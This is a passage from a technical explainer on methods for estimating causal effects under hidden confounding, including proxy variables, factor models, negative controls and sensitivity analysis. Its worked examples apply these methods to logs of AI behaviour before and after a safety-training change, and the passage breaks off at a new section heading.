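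Their procedure estimates the average of every cause in each class and assigns each unit to the class whose averages it most resembles. It then subtracts the class averages from both the outcome and the cause of interest, and regresses the outcome residuals on the cause residuals. Assigning units to the wrong class brings back some of the confounding. Suppose there are two equally common classes, and the averages of the cause and the outcome are both 1 higher in one class than in the other. The cause and the outcome also each have noise of variance 1, and the cause has no effect on the outcome. Ignoring the classes gives an estimated effect of 0.20. If 10% of units are assigned to the wrong class at random, the estimate is 0.08, and with 1% it is 0.01.

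Their theorem covers much more general patterns of error. The estimate based on the assigned classes differs from the one based on the true classes by at most

(2√2 / ρ²) × √(δ/α) × (size of the outcome / size of the cause)

Here δ is the share of units in the wrong class, α is the share in the smallest class, true or assigned, and ρ is the share of the cause's variation that remains within classes. "Size" means the root mean square. Dividing δ by 100 therefore divides the bound by 10. The bound is very loose. In the example with 1% of units misassigned, it is about 0.6, while the actual error is 0.01.

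A second result limits the misassigned share itself. Let S be the smallest squared distance between the averages of any two classes, summed over the logged causes. If the analyst has estimated the averages accurately enough, the expected share is at most

25Kσ² / S

where σ² is the largest variance of any cause within a class. For causes with thin-tailed distributions, including on/off settings, there is a second bound that shrinks exponentially as S grows.

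In the earlier example, each tool is on in 80% of risky requests and 10% of benign ones. With 100 such tools, the two bounds are 16% and 4%. With 12, both bounds exceed 100% and are useless, but assigning each request to the nearest average would misplace only about 0.2% of requests if the averages were known. A dozen settings can therefore be enough, but only if each is strongly related to riskiness and they are otherwise independent.

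Logging more requests doesn't make up for having too few causes. Sampling error shrinks as the log gets longer, but the error from misassignment doesn't, so it eventually dominates and ordinary confidence intervals become too narrow. To prevent this, S must generally grow faster than the number of units. When the causes have thin tails, S only has to grow faster than the logarithm of that number.

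Adams and Hansen simulated up to 1,000 units in ten classes. In large samples, their procedure misclassified about 7% of units with 125 causes and about 2% with 175. With 200 or more causes and enough units, its estimates were almost as accurate as those based on the true classes. They also compared the procedure with regressions that used the causes alone, including ridge regression and a method that predicts both the outcome and the cause of interest with boosted decision trees. When the classes strongly affected the outcome, the three best methods all used the recovered classes. This advantage largely disappeared when the classes had no effect of their own on the outcome.

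These results come close to the demonstration that Grimmer and colleagues had found missing. Class membership is not a linear function of the causes, so a linear regression misses part of the confounding, and the flexible alternative had to learn the pattern from at most 1,000 units. But the test was favourable because Adams and Hansen generated the data from the model their method assumes, with the right number of classes, and the confounding was extreme. Moving from one class to the next shifted the outcome by 20 or 40, while the noise had a standard deviation of 1 and no cause had an effect larger than 1.

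Adams and Hansen agree with Grimmer and colleagues that using a substitute confounder amounts to assuming a form for the regression. If the assumption is right, it can save data or computing time. Their case for adjusting by a substitute is sounder than Wang and Blei's original argument, because the target is well defined and the error has a limit. It is also narrower, because the method handles only one cause at a time. They consider the original aim of estimating any joint change to all the causes "too ambitious".

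Even an analyst who recovers the classes perfectly must choose how to average over them. When the effect differs between classes, their estimator gives more weight to classes in which the cause varies more. In the earlier log with two checkpoints, the router sends 83% of risky requests to the trained checkpoint but only 36% of benign ones. The checkpoint used therefore varies more among benign requests, so they get extra weight. The estimate would be that safety training lowers harmful compliance by 2.5 percentage points, compared with 3.35 on the actual mix of requests. To get the second figure, the analyst can weight the difference within each class by the size of the class.

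For logs with few causes, Adams and Hansen recommend a flexible regression on the causes themselves, or methods that use proxy variables for the hidden confounder.

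## Extra assumptions that make effects identifiable

D'Amour proved that a log of causes and outcomes is generally not enough to identify the causes' effects. He recommended either measuring extra variables that the confounder affects or reporting every effect that fits the log. Later papers also propose assuming that most causes have no effect, or that the outcome's distribution has a particular shape.

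### Two proxies for one confounder

A keyword filter that flags suspicious requests is a proxy variable for riskiness, since it responds to riskiness but makes errors. Adjusting for the flag as if it were riskiness usually reduces the bias without removing it. *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder* (2016) proved that two proxies with different roles can remove the bias completely. Statisticians now call this approach proximal inference. The proxies, V and W, must satisfy

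V ⊥ Y | A, U

W ⊥ (A, V) | U

V may affect the outcome only through the treatment A. W may affect the outcome, but the treatment must not affect W. V and W may be related only through the confounder U.

In the simplest linear case, A, V and W each equal U plus their own independent noise, and Y equals U. All the variances are 1, and the true effect of A is 0. Regressing Y on A gives a coefficient of 0.5. Adding W to the regression lowers it to 0.33, and adding V as well lowers it to 0.25. Proximal inference uses the same variables in two steps:

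1. Regress W on A and V. The prediction is Ŵ = (A + V)/3.
2. Regress Y on A and Ŵ. The coefficient on Ŵ is 1, and the coefficient on A is 0.

The second step works because the best prediction of Y from A and V is also (A + V)/3, so A adds nothing to the prediction once Ŵ is known. Since A doesn't affect W, it can predict W only through U. With A held fixed, V is related to W and Y only through U, so we can use V to work out how to convert a difference in W into a difference in Y.

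Outside linear models, a "bridge function" h(w, a) does the converting. Miao, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying effects of multiple treatments in the presence of unmeasured confounding*, state the condition for whole distributions. For averages, it is

E[Y | U = u, A = a] = E[h(W, a) | U = u]

The analyst can't solve this equation without seeing U, but can solve a version that contains only logged variables:

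E[Y | A = a, V = v] = E[h(W, a) | A = a, V = v]

The average outcome under treatment a is then E[h(W, a)], taken over all units. In the linear example, h(w, a) = w. If A had effect b and U had effect g, h(w, a) would be ba + gw.

A further condition, completeness, ensures that any solution to the second equation also solves the first. Let d(u) be the difference between the two sides of the first equation. Under the second equation, d(U) averages to zero at every value of V among units with the same A. Completeness means that only a d that is zero everywhere can do this. If U takes k values, V must take at least k values, and the table of probabilities P(u | a, v) must be invertible. For an on/off confounder, it's enough that V and U are correlated at each value of A. Miao and colleagues point out that completeness can't be tested in general, though an analyst can check it within some specific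 models.

### The two checkpoints again

In the earlier log with a router, safety training lowered harmful compliance by 3.35 percentage points, but an analyst who didn't know which requests were risky estimated a rise of 2.35 points. Suppose the log also records whether the keyword filter flagged the request (W) and whether the user signed up with a disposable email address (V). Each is true of 80% of risky requests and 10% of benign ones. Given riskiness, W and V are independent of each other and of the checkpoint.

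Adjusting for the flag alone still gives the wrong sign, a rise of 0.2 points. For the bridge function, the analyst looks at the old checkpoint's requests. Among those from disposable addresses, 42.9% have a flag and 9.94% end in harm. Among the others, the figures are 11.7% and 1.46%. The two values of h must therefore satisfy

0.429 h(1) + 0.571 h(0) = 0.0994

0.117 h(1) + 0.883 h(0) = 0.0146

The solution h is about 25.4% for flagged requests and −1.7% for the rest. It can be negative because h is not itself a harm rate. Flags appear on 31% of all requests, so the average of h is 6.7%, the correct rate for the old checkpoint on the common mix. The same calculation gives 3.35% for the trained checkpoint, so the analyst has recovered the effect without knowing how risky any request is.

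The email address might qualify as V because the model never receives it. The keyword flag might qualify as W, provided the router doesn't use it. The number of follow-up messages would not qualify as W, since a refusal from the trained checkpoint can prompt the user to write again. *Regression-Based Proximal Causal Inference* (2024) suggests outcomes from before the treatment as possible proxies. In a log, that could be how often the same user got harmful answers before the new checkpoint was deployed. According to *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026), the conditions on V also allow the treatment to affect V, instead of V affecting the treatment, and allow the two to share a confounder of their own.

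The requirement that certain effects be absent is harder to defend. In the linear example, the estimated effect of A is −0.2 instead of 0 if either V raises the outcome by 0.2 per unit or A raises W by 0.2. The two regressions fit equally well in each case, so neither violation can be detected from the log. *Automating the Selection of Proxy Variables of Unmeasured Confounders* (2024) studies how to choose proxies from data when the candidates may affect the outcome, but any such method has to restrict the model in some other way.

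A proxy can also be valid but too weak to be useful. With 1,000 conversations, the standard error of the proximal estimate in the linear example is about 0.04, but it rises to about 0.32 if V responds to U only a tenth as strongly. There must also be enough proxies for the number of confounders. Miao and colleagues simulated six causes and two confounders. Two proxies of each kind gave estimates with little bias, while one of each kind left four of the five confounded effects biased.

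### One auxiliary variable and a factor model

Miao and colleagues combine the correlations among causes, which proximal inference doesn't use, with a variable that affects the outcome only through the causes. If there is one confounder, a single such variable can be enough, and the analyst doesn't need W.

Suppose a log records three settings, each equal to U plus noise. The first setting is the number of attached files. The company shows a random half of users a button that makes attaching files easier, and the button raises that number by one. The outcome equals U, so none of the settings affects it. Regressing the outcome on the three settings and the button gives coefficients of 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and −0.25. The button's coefficient is negative because, among users with the same number of files, those with the button would have attached fewer without it, so their U tends to be lower.

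The analyst knows that the button has no direct effect, so its coefficient of −0.25 must come from confounding. Since the button moves the first setting by one unit, the bias in that setting's coefficient must be 0.25. In the factor model, U is equally related to all three settings, so the other two coefficients have the same bias. Subtracting 0.25 from each setting's coefficient leaves the correct effects of zero.

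An ordinary instrumental-variable analysis would need at least one instrument per cause. Imai and Jiang show that, without assumptions about how the causes combine, the number of distinct values the instruments must take doubles with each on/off cause, reaching about a thousand for ten causes. Miao and colleagues avoid this by relying on the factor model, so they must specify the number of confounders correctly. They also need the auxiliary variable to have no direct effect on the outcome. The button would fail as an auxiliary variable if it came with a warning about misuse that discouraged harmful requests. When they gave the auxiliary variables direct effects of 0.2 or 0.3 in a simulation, instrumental variables, proximal inference and their own method were all biased for the confounded causes, and none did consistently better than the others.

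### Causes that serve as proxies for one another

Wang and Blei apply the idea of proxies within the list of causes. In *Multiple Causes*, they divide the causes into three groups. The first, A_C, contains the causes whose effect the analyst wants to know. The second, A_X, takes the role of W. A function f of the third group, A_N, takes the role of V, and it must satisfy the exclusion condition

f(A_N) ⊥ Y | U, A_C, A_X

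They add two completeness conditions, which say roughly that f(A_N) is informative enough about U, and A_X about f(A_N).

The simplest f is a cause with no effect on the outcome. In a log, this could be the colour theme of the user's interface. The model never receives it, but it may differ between programmers and other users. The number of attached files wouldn't qualify by itself, because a file can contain material the model needs to give a harmful answer.

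Wang and Blei want to allow more than this, but the f in their example fails their own condition. In the example, bread and butter bring joy only when served together, and f is true when exactly one of them is on the table. The outcome depends on f, because meals with exactly one of them never bring joy, while meals with both or neither sometimes do.

They also write that the analyst needn't know f, only that it exists, and that two causes without effects are enough to identify the effect of each cause. A linear log with four causes, each equal to U plus noise, is a counterexample. If the naive regression gives coefficients of 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, with a residual variance of 1.2, at least two models fit.

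| | Effects of causes 1 and 2 | Effects of causes 3 and 4 | Effect of U on the outcome | Variance of the outcome's own noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Second model | −0.2 | 0 | 2 | 0.4 |

The two models produce exactly the same log, and each has two causes with no effect. An analyst who knows that cause 1 has no effect can choose the first model, because the whole coefficient of 0.2 must then be bias. An analyst who knows only that two causes have no effect cannot choose between the models. Wang and Blei's formula for the effect contains f, so an analyst must choose an f to evaluate it.

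### When most causes have no effect

Miao and colleagues break such ties by assuming that more than half of the confounded causes have no effect. The analyst doesn't need to know in advance which ones. Suppose a log has five causes, each equal to U plus noise, and the naive coefficients are 0.17 on four of them and 0.67 on the fifth. Confounding adds the same amount to every coefficient because U affects the causes equally. If most of the causes have no effect, that amount must be 0.17, so the fifth cause has an effect of 0.5 and the others have none.

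Usually a confounder affects some causes more than others, so the bias varies too. In the linear model with one confounder,

coefficient on cause j = effect of cause j + γⱼ × δ

where γⱼ is the coefficient on cause j in a regression of U on all the causes, and δ is the effect of U on the outcome. Factor analysis supplies γⱼ. If we plot the naive coefficients against γⱼ, the causes without effects lie on a line through the origin with slope δ. Miao and colleagues find that line by minimising the median squared distance from it, which lets them ignore the active causes as outliers.

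Their theorem allows at most (c − q)/2 active causes among the c causes that the confounders affect, where q is the number of confounders. With five such causes and one confounder, two may be active. The theorem also requires that the factor model be unique up to a relabelling or rotation of U, and that any q of the confounded causes be informative about all the confounders. The outcome model can take any form. Causes unrelated to U don't count towards c, so an analyst can't satisfy the condition by adding irrelevant fields to the log.

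If most of the causes are active, the method identifies the wrong ones. Suppose three of the five causes have an effect of 0.2. The coefficients are then 0.37 on those three and 0.17 on the others. An analyst who assumes that most causes are inactive will take 0.37 as the bias and conclude that the three active causes do nothing and the other two lower the outcome by 0.2.

Small effects can also bias the estimates. Miao and colleagues simulated eight causes, seven of them confounded, and two confounders. Their estimates had little bias when only two confounded causes affected the outcome, each with an effect of 1. When two more causes had effects of 0.2, the estimates were generally biased, sometimes by more than those from ordinary regression. Assuming too few confounders also caused bias, and assuming too many made the factor analysis fail.

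They then applied the method to 17 genes that might influence the weight of 227 mice. Its results matched those of ordinary regression and the auxiliary-variable method for four of the genes. But earlier researchers had selected all 17 because they seemed likely to affect weight, so it is hard to believe that most of them have no effect. A statistical test also rejected the main analysis's assumption that there was a single confounder.

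A log could satisfy the condition if most of its fields were display preferences, such as text size, that don't affect the outcome, and the checkpoint was one of the few fields that do. Whether the code runner is on would not count as one of the fields without an effect, because it changes what the system can do, and operators choose many logged settings for that purpose.

Even without the majority assumption, we can test whether at least one cause has an effect. If none did, all the coefficients would be proportional to γⱼ. In the log with five causes, they would then be equal, but they include both 0.17 and 0.67, so at least one cause has an effect. Miao and colleagues turn this into a test that needs only the factor model and its completeness condition. Passing the test doesn't show that the causes have no effect, because the coefficients would also be equal if all five causes had the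 same nonzero effect.

### The shape of an on/off outcome

Kong, Yang and Wang (2019), in *Identifiability of causal effects with multiple causes and a binary outcome*, use neither proxies nor inactive causes. Their outcome occurs when a weighted sum of the causes and U reaches a threshold T that varies between units:

Y = 1 if T ≤ α + β₁A₁ + … + βₘAₘ + γU, and 0 otherwise

The analyst must know the distribution of T. A logistic distribution gives logistic regression, and a normal one gives probit regression. The causes must be normally distributed and depend linearly on a single confounder, U, that affects at least three of them. For at least one of these causes, the analyst must also know whether U pushes the cause and the outcome in the same direction. Kong and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the effects can be identified from the log if and only if T is neither constant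 nor normally distributed.

Identification comes from the shape of the curve relating the causes to the probability of the outcome. Given the causes, the remaining variation in U is normal and adds to the variation in T. If T is normal, the total is also normal, so the curve has the same shape however strong the confounding is. If T is logistic, adding a normal variable changes the shape slightly, and the size of that change shows how strong the confounding is.

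The change can be very small. Suppose three causes each equal U plus noise and have no effect on the outcome, γ is 1, and T is logistic. A logistic regression with no confounding, in which each cause raises the log-odds by 0.24, produces almost the same curve. The two curves never differ by more than 0.2 percentage points, so an analyst would need a log of several million conversations to tell the models apart reliably.

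An error in the assumed distribution can therefore be mistaken for confounding. Suppose U doesn't affect the outcome, each cause has a coefficient of 0.25, and T is the sum of a logistic variable and a normal one with standard deviation 0.5. The log is then identical to the one with confounding and no effects. An analyst who assumes that T is logistic will attribute the normal part to a confounder and conclude that the causes have no effect.

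Kong and colleagues report that their estimates did better than naive regression in simulations that met their conditions, and tolerated some misspecification of the outcome model. They warn that the result depends on parametric assumptions about both the causes and the outcome. The result doesn't hold in general with more than one confounder. The logarithm of the length of an operator's instructions might be close enough to normally distributed to serve as one of the causes, but the checkpoint has only two values, so the theorem doesn't cover the effect of safety training itself.

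### A range of effects for each strength of confounding

When none of these assumptions is credible, the analyst can report how the answer changes with the strength of the confounding. This is sensitivity analysis. Zheng and colleagues measure the strength by R², the share of the outcome's remaining variance, once the causes are known, that the confounder explains. In the linear model with one confounder, the bias in comparing two settings of the causes is at most

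√R² × (residual standard deviation of Y) × |difference in expected U| / (remaining standard deviation of U)

The last two quantities come from the factor model and the residual standard deviation comes from the log, so only R² needs an assumption. If the residual variance in the log with five causes is 7/6, the estimated effect of raising one cause by one unit has a bias of at most 0.44 × √R².

| Assumed R² | Effect of each of the four causes | Effect of the fifth cause |
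|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 14% | 0.00 to 0.33 | 0.50 to 0.83 |
| 50% | −0.15 to 0.48 | 0.35 to 0.98 |
| 100% | −0.27 to 0.61 | 0.23 to 1.11 |

The naive coefficient is always in the middle of the range. Zheng and colleagues define the robustness value as the R² at which a range first reaches zero. It is 14% for the first four causes. The fifth cause's effect is positive even if the confounder explains all the remaining variance, so the analyst can be sure of its sign if the factor model and the linear outcome model are right.

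The analyst still has to argue for a plausible R². Zheng and colleagues suggest comparing the confounder with recorded variables. The fifth cause explains 31% of the outcome's variance that the other four leave unexplained. If the confounder were that strong, the fifth cause's effect would lie between 0.42 and 0.91, and the effect of each of the other four between −0.08 and 0.41. But the choice of benchmark can decide the conclusion. Each of the first four causes explains only 3%, and a confounder of that strength would put their effects between 0.09 and 0.24. This range excludes the truth if the first four effects are 0 and the fifth is 0.5, which was the conclusion of the majority argument.

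Effects that share a confounder also can't vary independently. In this example, if the bias in one coefficient is 0.17, it is 0.17 in all of them. Zheng and colleagues use such links to search for the strength and direction of confounding that make the effects smallest in total. Here the search gives a bias of 0.17, and so the same answer as the majority rule.

They tried this on a simulated genetic study with 500 on/off causes and three confounders, in which 90% of the effects were tiny. The widest ranges contained 498 of the 500 true effects. They also scored how well each method separated large effects from tiny ones, with 0.5 being chance and 1 being perfect. The naive estimates scored 0.54. The smallest total effects scored 0.73 when the factor model had the correct three dimensions, but 0.61 with two dimensions and 0.64 with four.

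The ranges are only as reliable as the factor model. For outcomes that aren't normally distributed, they also rely on the assumption, described earlier, that the dependence between confounder and outcome is joint-normal. That assumption is reasonable if harm always increases with riskiness, and in Zheng and colleagues' simulations the results for several other forms of dependence stayed within the widest ranges. It would be less reasonable for a confounder whose intermediate values lead to the worst outcomes. A user's expertise would be one example if novices can't use the system to do harm and experts don't need it.

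In an AI log, this analysis might work for the number of enabled tools if the only confounder is riskiness, which also affects many other settings. It would not work for the checkpoint if users' persistence affects the router but no other logged cause, because the range could then exclude the true effect of safety training even at an R² of 100%.

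## One training intervention and many logged behaviours

The methods described so far deal with several causes and one outcome. But in a log from before and after a safety-training change, each conversation usually has one cause of interest, the checkpoint that answered, and many outcomes, such as harmful help, refusals, warnings and unauthorised tool use.

The deconfounder doesn't work on a log with only one training intervention, because its factor model needs correlations among several causes. With one cause, every confounder is also a single-cause confounder, and Wang and Blei assume that all of these are recorded. A factor model could be fitted only to the correlations among the behaviours.

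### Factoring the behaviours

Suppose a company tosses a coin to decide which checkpoint answers each conversation, so nothing confounds the comparison. A is 1 for the trained checkpoint and 0 for the old one, U is the riskiness of the request, and each behaviour has a harm score

Yⱼ = −A + U + εⱼ

where U and the noise terms εⱼ are independent with variance 1. Training lowers every score by 1, and a simple comparison of averages between the two checkpoints finds this.

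Suppose an analyst fits a factor model to the behaviours and adjusts for the factor it finds. The behaviours are correlated because they all contain −A + U, so this sum is the factor, Z. Each behaviour then equals Z + εⱼ, so a regression on A and Z gives training an effect of 0. Holding Z fixed means comparing conversations with the same general level of harm. A conversation from after the training can match one from before it only if its request was one unit riskier, which cancels the benefit of the training.

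The error grows as more behaviours are logged. If the analyst estimates Z for each behaviour by averaging the other behaviours, the estimated effect is −0.5 with two behaviours, −0.1 with ten and −0.01 with a hundred. A predictive check wouldn't catch the mistake, since the factor model describes the behaviours correctly. Wang and Blei argued that their substitute confounder excludes mediators because the factor model never uses the outcome. That argument doesn't apply here, because the factor model uses only outcomes.

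Subtracting each checkpoint's average from every behaviour before fitting the factor model removes the effect from the factor, but it doesn't correct for confounding. The remaining variation is U + εⱼ, and the estimate goes back to −1. However, the factor now has the same average under both checkpoints, so adding it to the regression can't change the estimated effect, even in a log with severe confounding. Adding it can also make the estimate look too precise. In this example, the reported standard error would be about 30% too small, because it is calculated as if chance differences in riskiness between the two groups had been removed.

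### What the correlations leave open

The same difficulty arises in gene-expression studies, which measure the activity of thousands of genes in each sample and ask which of them a disease or treatment changes. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2015), in *Confounder Adjustment in Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, put several of the methods from that field into one framework. With a single latent variable U, the model is

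Yⱼ = βⱼA + γⱼU + εⱼ

observed difference in behaviour j = βⱼ + γⱼα

Here βⱼ is the effect of training that doesn't pass through U, γⱼ is how strongly U affects behaviour j, and α is how much higher U is, on average, under the trained checkpoint. We can calculate the observed differences from the log. If U affects at least three behaviours, we can also find γⱼ by subtracting the checkpoint averages and factoring what remains, but together these quantities still don't determine α.

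We also can't tell from the log what kind of variable U is. If U is the riskiness of requests, γⱼα is bias and the effect of training is βⱼ. If U is a general caution that the model learned from training, U is a mediator, γⱼα is part of the effect, and the observed difference is the right answer. Wang and colleagues prefer βⱼ because they have in mind laboratory artefacts, such as those from running treated and untreated samples on different machines. Using a different automated grader for each checkpoint would produce the same kind of artefact. But a developer who wants to know whether training made the model more cautious shouldn't adjust for U if U is that caution.

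Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Sensitivity to Unobserved Confounding in Studies with Factor-structured Outcomes*, extend to many outcomes the kind of sensitivity analysis described earlier for many causes. They measure confounding by R², which here is the share of the variance in the treatment that the confounder explains. For a change of checkpoint,

|bias in the effect on behaviour j| ≤ (|γⱼ| / σ) × √(R² / (1 − R²))

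where σ is the standard deviation of A. One assumed number therefore gives a range for every behaviour. In the coin-toss example the randomisation sets R² to 0, so there is no bias to correct and the effect is −1.

If the company hadn't randomised but the log looked the same, an R² of 10% would put each effect between −1.67 and −0.33, and an R² of 20% would extend the range to zero. In the earlier example where a router sent most risky requests to the trained checkpoint, riskiness explained 19% of the variance in which checkpoint answered. So ordinary confounding could account for nearly all of the observed difference. If the company moves all its traffic to the new checkpoint on one date, anything else that changed on that date explains 100% of the variance in treatment, and the formula gives no limit.

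### Control outcomes

To learn α, the analyst can look for an outcome that the treatment can't affect, which epidemiologists call a negative control outcome. *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* describes a study of COVID-19 vaccines among US veterans. Researchers think the vaccines can't affect infections in the first 10 days, so a method that finds an effect in those days must be biased.

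The guidance paper *Negative controls and how to use them* stresses that the control has to share the hidden confounders of the outcome of interest. Even then, according to the paper, the control can mislead. It may show no association because two biases cancel, or show one because of measurement error that doesn't affect the main outcome.

Gene-expression researchers also use controls to correct the bias, with a family of methods called Removing Unwanted Variation. Wang and colleagues show that one of these, RUV-4, amounts to solving the equation above for α. Suppose the control is a keyword filter's score for suspicious wording in the user's first message, which is sent before any checkpoint answers.

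| Logged variable | γⱼ | Observed difference | Bias, with α = 0.5 | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious wording (control) | 0.8 | +0.4 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Harmful help | 1.0 | −0.3 | +0.5 | −0.8 |
| Unauthorised tool use | 0.6 | −0.2 | +0.3 | −0.5 |

The control's effect is zero, so its entire difference of 0.4 is bias, and α is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Multiplying 0.5 by γⱼ gives the bias in the other two rows. Training lowered harmful help by 0.8, but the raw comparison shows a drop of only 0.3.

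The analyst needs at least one control per confounder, and the confounders must affect the controls differently enough for the analyst to tell the confounders apart. Wang and colleagues prove that with many outcomes and many controls, the estimates become as precise as if the confounders had been recorded. They simulated 5,000 outcomes and 30 controls, far more than most logs of AI behaviour could supply.

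Choosing the controls is harder. *Building A Theoretical Foundation for Combining Negative Controls and Replicates* (2023) uses two kinds on a set of brain samples. Spike-in controls are molecules that the laboratory adds to each sample in known amounts, so differences in their readings come from the measurement. The counterpart in an AI log would be a fixed set of old answers that the company sends to its grader every week with the new ones. If their scores change, the grader has changed. But because the old answers stay the same, the company can't use them to detect that users have started to send riskier requests.

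Housekeeping genes are active in nearly all cells, and researchers assume that the treatment doesn't affect them. A developer might similarly choose behaviours that the safety training didn't target, such as accuracy in arithmetic or the use of bullet points. These would still change if the requests or the grader changed. But training that makes a model refuse more often could also make it refuse some arithmetic questions, and accuracy in arithmetic would then no longer be a valid control.

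If training shifts a supposed control by b, the estimated effect on behaviour j is off by −γⱼb/γ_control. Suppose the analyst had replaced the filter with a model behaviour that also has γ = 0.8, and training lowered that behaviour by 0.2. The estimate for harmful help would then be −0.55 instead of −0.8. If the control barely responded to riskiness, with γ = 0.1, the same shift would produce an error of 2. Even a small effect of training on a weak control can therefore bias the estimate badly.

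Variables recorded before the checkpoint answers, such as the user's history of harmful answers (mentioned earlier as a possible proxy), avoid this problem. But according to *How to compare instrumental variable and conventional regression analyses*, a rare control gives imprecise results, and serious harm may be too rare to work well as one. The user's history also doesn't reflect the company's change of grader on the release date.

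### Surrogate variables

Often nobody can name a control with confidence. Jeffrey Leek and John Storey proposed surrogate variable analysis for gene-expression data in 2007 and 2008, and it needs no such list. *Systematic review of genome-wide gene expression studies of bipolar disorder* gives its three steps:

1. Remove the differences associated with the variable of interest from every gene.
2. Find the genes responsible for the patterns that remain.
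3. Build a surrogate variable from each such group of genes and adjust for it.

An early version selects the genes least correlated with the treatment, on the assumption that the treatment doesn't affect them, and uses their main patterns of variation as the surrogates. A later version repeatedly reweights the genes by how likely each is to be unaffected.

Wang and colleagues warn that the early version "can easily fail", because confounding can hide a real effect and leave only a small correlation. Suppose the trained checkpoint receives riskier requests, which add 0.5 to every behaviour, while training lowers half of the behaviours by 0.5 and doesn't affect the rest. The behaviours that training lowered show no difference between checkpoints, so the method classes them as unaffected. Their common factor is unrelated to the checkpoint, so adjusting for it changes nothing. The analyst wrongly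 concludes that training had no effect on the behaviours it improved and that it worsened the others by 0.5.

A more principled alternative is to assume that training has no effect on most behaviours. Miao and colleagues applied the same majority rule to causes, but here the analyst fits the line to the observed differences, and its slope is α. Wang and colleagues prove that with r confounders, α is identifiable if training affects at most (p − r)/2 of the p behaviours and the γⱼ satisfy a further condition.

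The coin-toss example violates this assumption completely. Every behaviour has an observed difference of −1 and a γⱼ of 1, so a line with slope −1 fits all of them. The method attributes the whole difference to confounding and estimates every effect as 0, the same wrong answer as before. In a study of 5,000 genes, it is reasonable to expect a treatment to have no effect on most of them. But companies choose which behaviours to log partly because they want safety training to change them.

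Adjusting for surrogates can also remove the effect the analyst is looking for. *Blind estimation and correction of microarray batch effect* lists this among the method's disadvantages, because the surrogates may capture unknown but important biological differences between samples. In an AI log, a broad rise in caution would be easy to mistake for an artefact.

### Three behaviours that don't influence one another

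Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2020) call outcomes parallel if they are independent of one another given the treatment and the confounder. Their main result in *The Promises of Parallel Outcomes* requires parallel outcomes but no controls, and it allows training to change every outcome.

Two outcomes are too few to identify the treatment's effects. Zhou and colleagues give two models with a hidden on/off confounder that produce exactly the same data on two on/off outcomes. The treatment raises the probability of one of these outcomes by 20 percentage points in one model and by 26 in the other. With three outcomes, the effects are identifiable under two further conditions.

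In the earlier router example, riskiness is hidden and 10% of the old checkpoint's requests are risky. That checkpoint gives harmful help on 20% of risky requests and 1% of benign ones. Suppose the log also records whether the model added a warning (60% of risky requests, 10% of benign ones) and whether it opened its browser (50% and 10%). Assume the three behaviours are independent given riskiness. Both columns below are percentages of all the old checkpoint's requests.

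| Other behaviours in the answer | All requests | Requests with harmful help |
|---|---|---|
| Warning and browser | 3.9% | 0.609% |
| Warning only | 11.1% | 0.681% |
| Browser only | 10.1% | 0.481% |
| Neither | 74.9% | 1.129% |

Multiply the first column by some rate λ and subtract it from the second. If λ is the harm rate for benign requests, the benign requests cancel and only the risky ones remain. Among those, warnings and browser use are independent, so the first and last entries must have the same product as the middle two:

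(0.609 − 3.9λ)(1.129 − 74.9λ) = (0.681 − 11.1λ)(0.481 − 10.1λ)

The same reasoning applies if λ is the harm rate for risky requests, so the equation has two solutions, 0.01 and 0.20. The analyst has recovered both harm rates without seeing which requests were risky. Since 2.9% of all answers were harmful, 10% of the requests must have been risky.

Repeating the steps for the trained checkpoint gives harm rates of 0.5% and 10%, with half the requests risky. The result is the same whether or not training also changed the use of warnings or the browser. Applied to the common mix of requests, these rates give the correct effect of −3.35 percentage points.

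One condition is that warnings and browser use are correlated under each checkpoint, which the analyst can check. The other is that riskiness changes at least one behaviour in the same direction under both checkpoints. The analyst must assume this to match the groups across checkpoints, because the calculation finds two groups of requests under each checkpoint but doesn't label them. Matching them the wrong way round would turn the reduction of 3.35 points into a rise of 0.45. That could happen if training had dealt so well with openly dangerous requests that harmless-looking ones now caused more harm.

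The independence assumption is hard to defend for AI behaviours, because behaviours within a single answer influence one another. For example, one decision to refuse prevents harmful help and also makes browser use less likely. Zhou and colleagues chose laboratory results that were unlikely to affect each other directly. A log analyst could take three separate requests from each user and treat the user's intentions as the confounder, though a refusal may change what the user asks next.

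A shared grader creates the same problem even if the behaviours are independent. Suppose an automated grader misreads 5% of conversations from both checkpoints and reports all three behaviours in each of them. These conversations form a third hidden group, but the method allows for only two. It estimates that training lowered harmful help by 4.5 points instead of 3.35. This is still better than the raw comparison, which shows a rise of 2.2 points. With three on/off behaviours, the model has as many unknowns as the log has independent frequencies (15 of each), so checking the fit would rarely reveal the problem. Recording outcomes at more levels could let the model include more hidden groups, and using separate graders would remove this source of dependence.

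The method also needs a lot of data. In simulations with 1,000 units, it removed much of the bias in the estimated outcome rates, but the estimates had standard deviations of 9 to 11 percentage points. The crude rates were biased by 3 to 5 points but varied by only about 2, so their typical error was smaller in all six cases.

Zhou and colleagues also simulated an extra confounder that affected the treatment and only one of the outcomes. As they made it stronger, the bias in the estimated effect on that outcome grew from 4 to 47 points, while the other two estimates stayed about as accurate. A company could create such a confounder for unauthorised tool use if it tightened tool permissions for the same customers who received the new checkpoint. Its estimate for unauthorised tool use could then be badly biased even if its estimates for the other behaviours were accurate.

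When all the variables are normally distributed and the relations are linear, three outcomes are no longer enough. Zhou and colleagues then need at least five outcomes for one confounder and must assume that training leaves some of them unaffected, though these can be a minority. For each behaviour, the analyst can calculate the value α would have if training had no effect on it. This value is the same for all the unaffected behaviours. If the values for six behaviours are 0.5, 0.5, −0.3, 0.1, −0.8 and 0.2, the two behaviours with matching values must be the unaffected ones, provided that no affected behaviours have matching values by coincidence.

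They applied this version to blood and urine tests from 1,852 people, using a marker of nicotine exposure as the treatment. Of the 11 test results, the method selected four as affected by smoking, including vitamin C and cadmium, in line with earlier research. There is no reason to expect smoking to change the other test results in proportion to a hidden confounder's effects on them. Safety training might come close to this if it most reduces the kinds of harm that risky requests had most increased. The affected behaviours would then agree with one another, as in the coin-toss example, and the method would mistake them for the unaffected ones.

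The linear version still estimates the total effect of training when the behaviours share a mediator. For example, if training raises a general caution that affects every behaviour, the random part of that caution becomes another latent factor. The conditions then apply to the total effects, so some behaviours must remain unchanged even after caution rises.

### Factors learned from earlier periods

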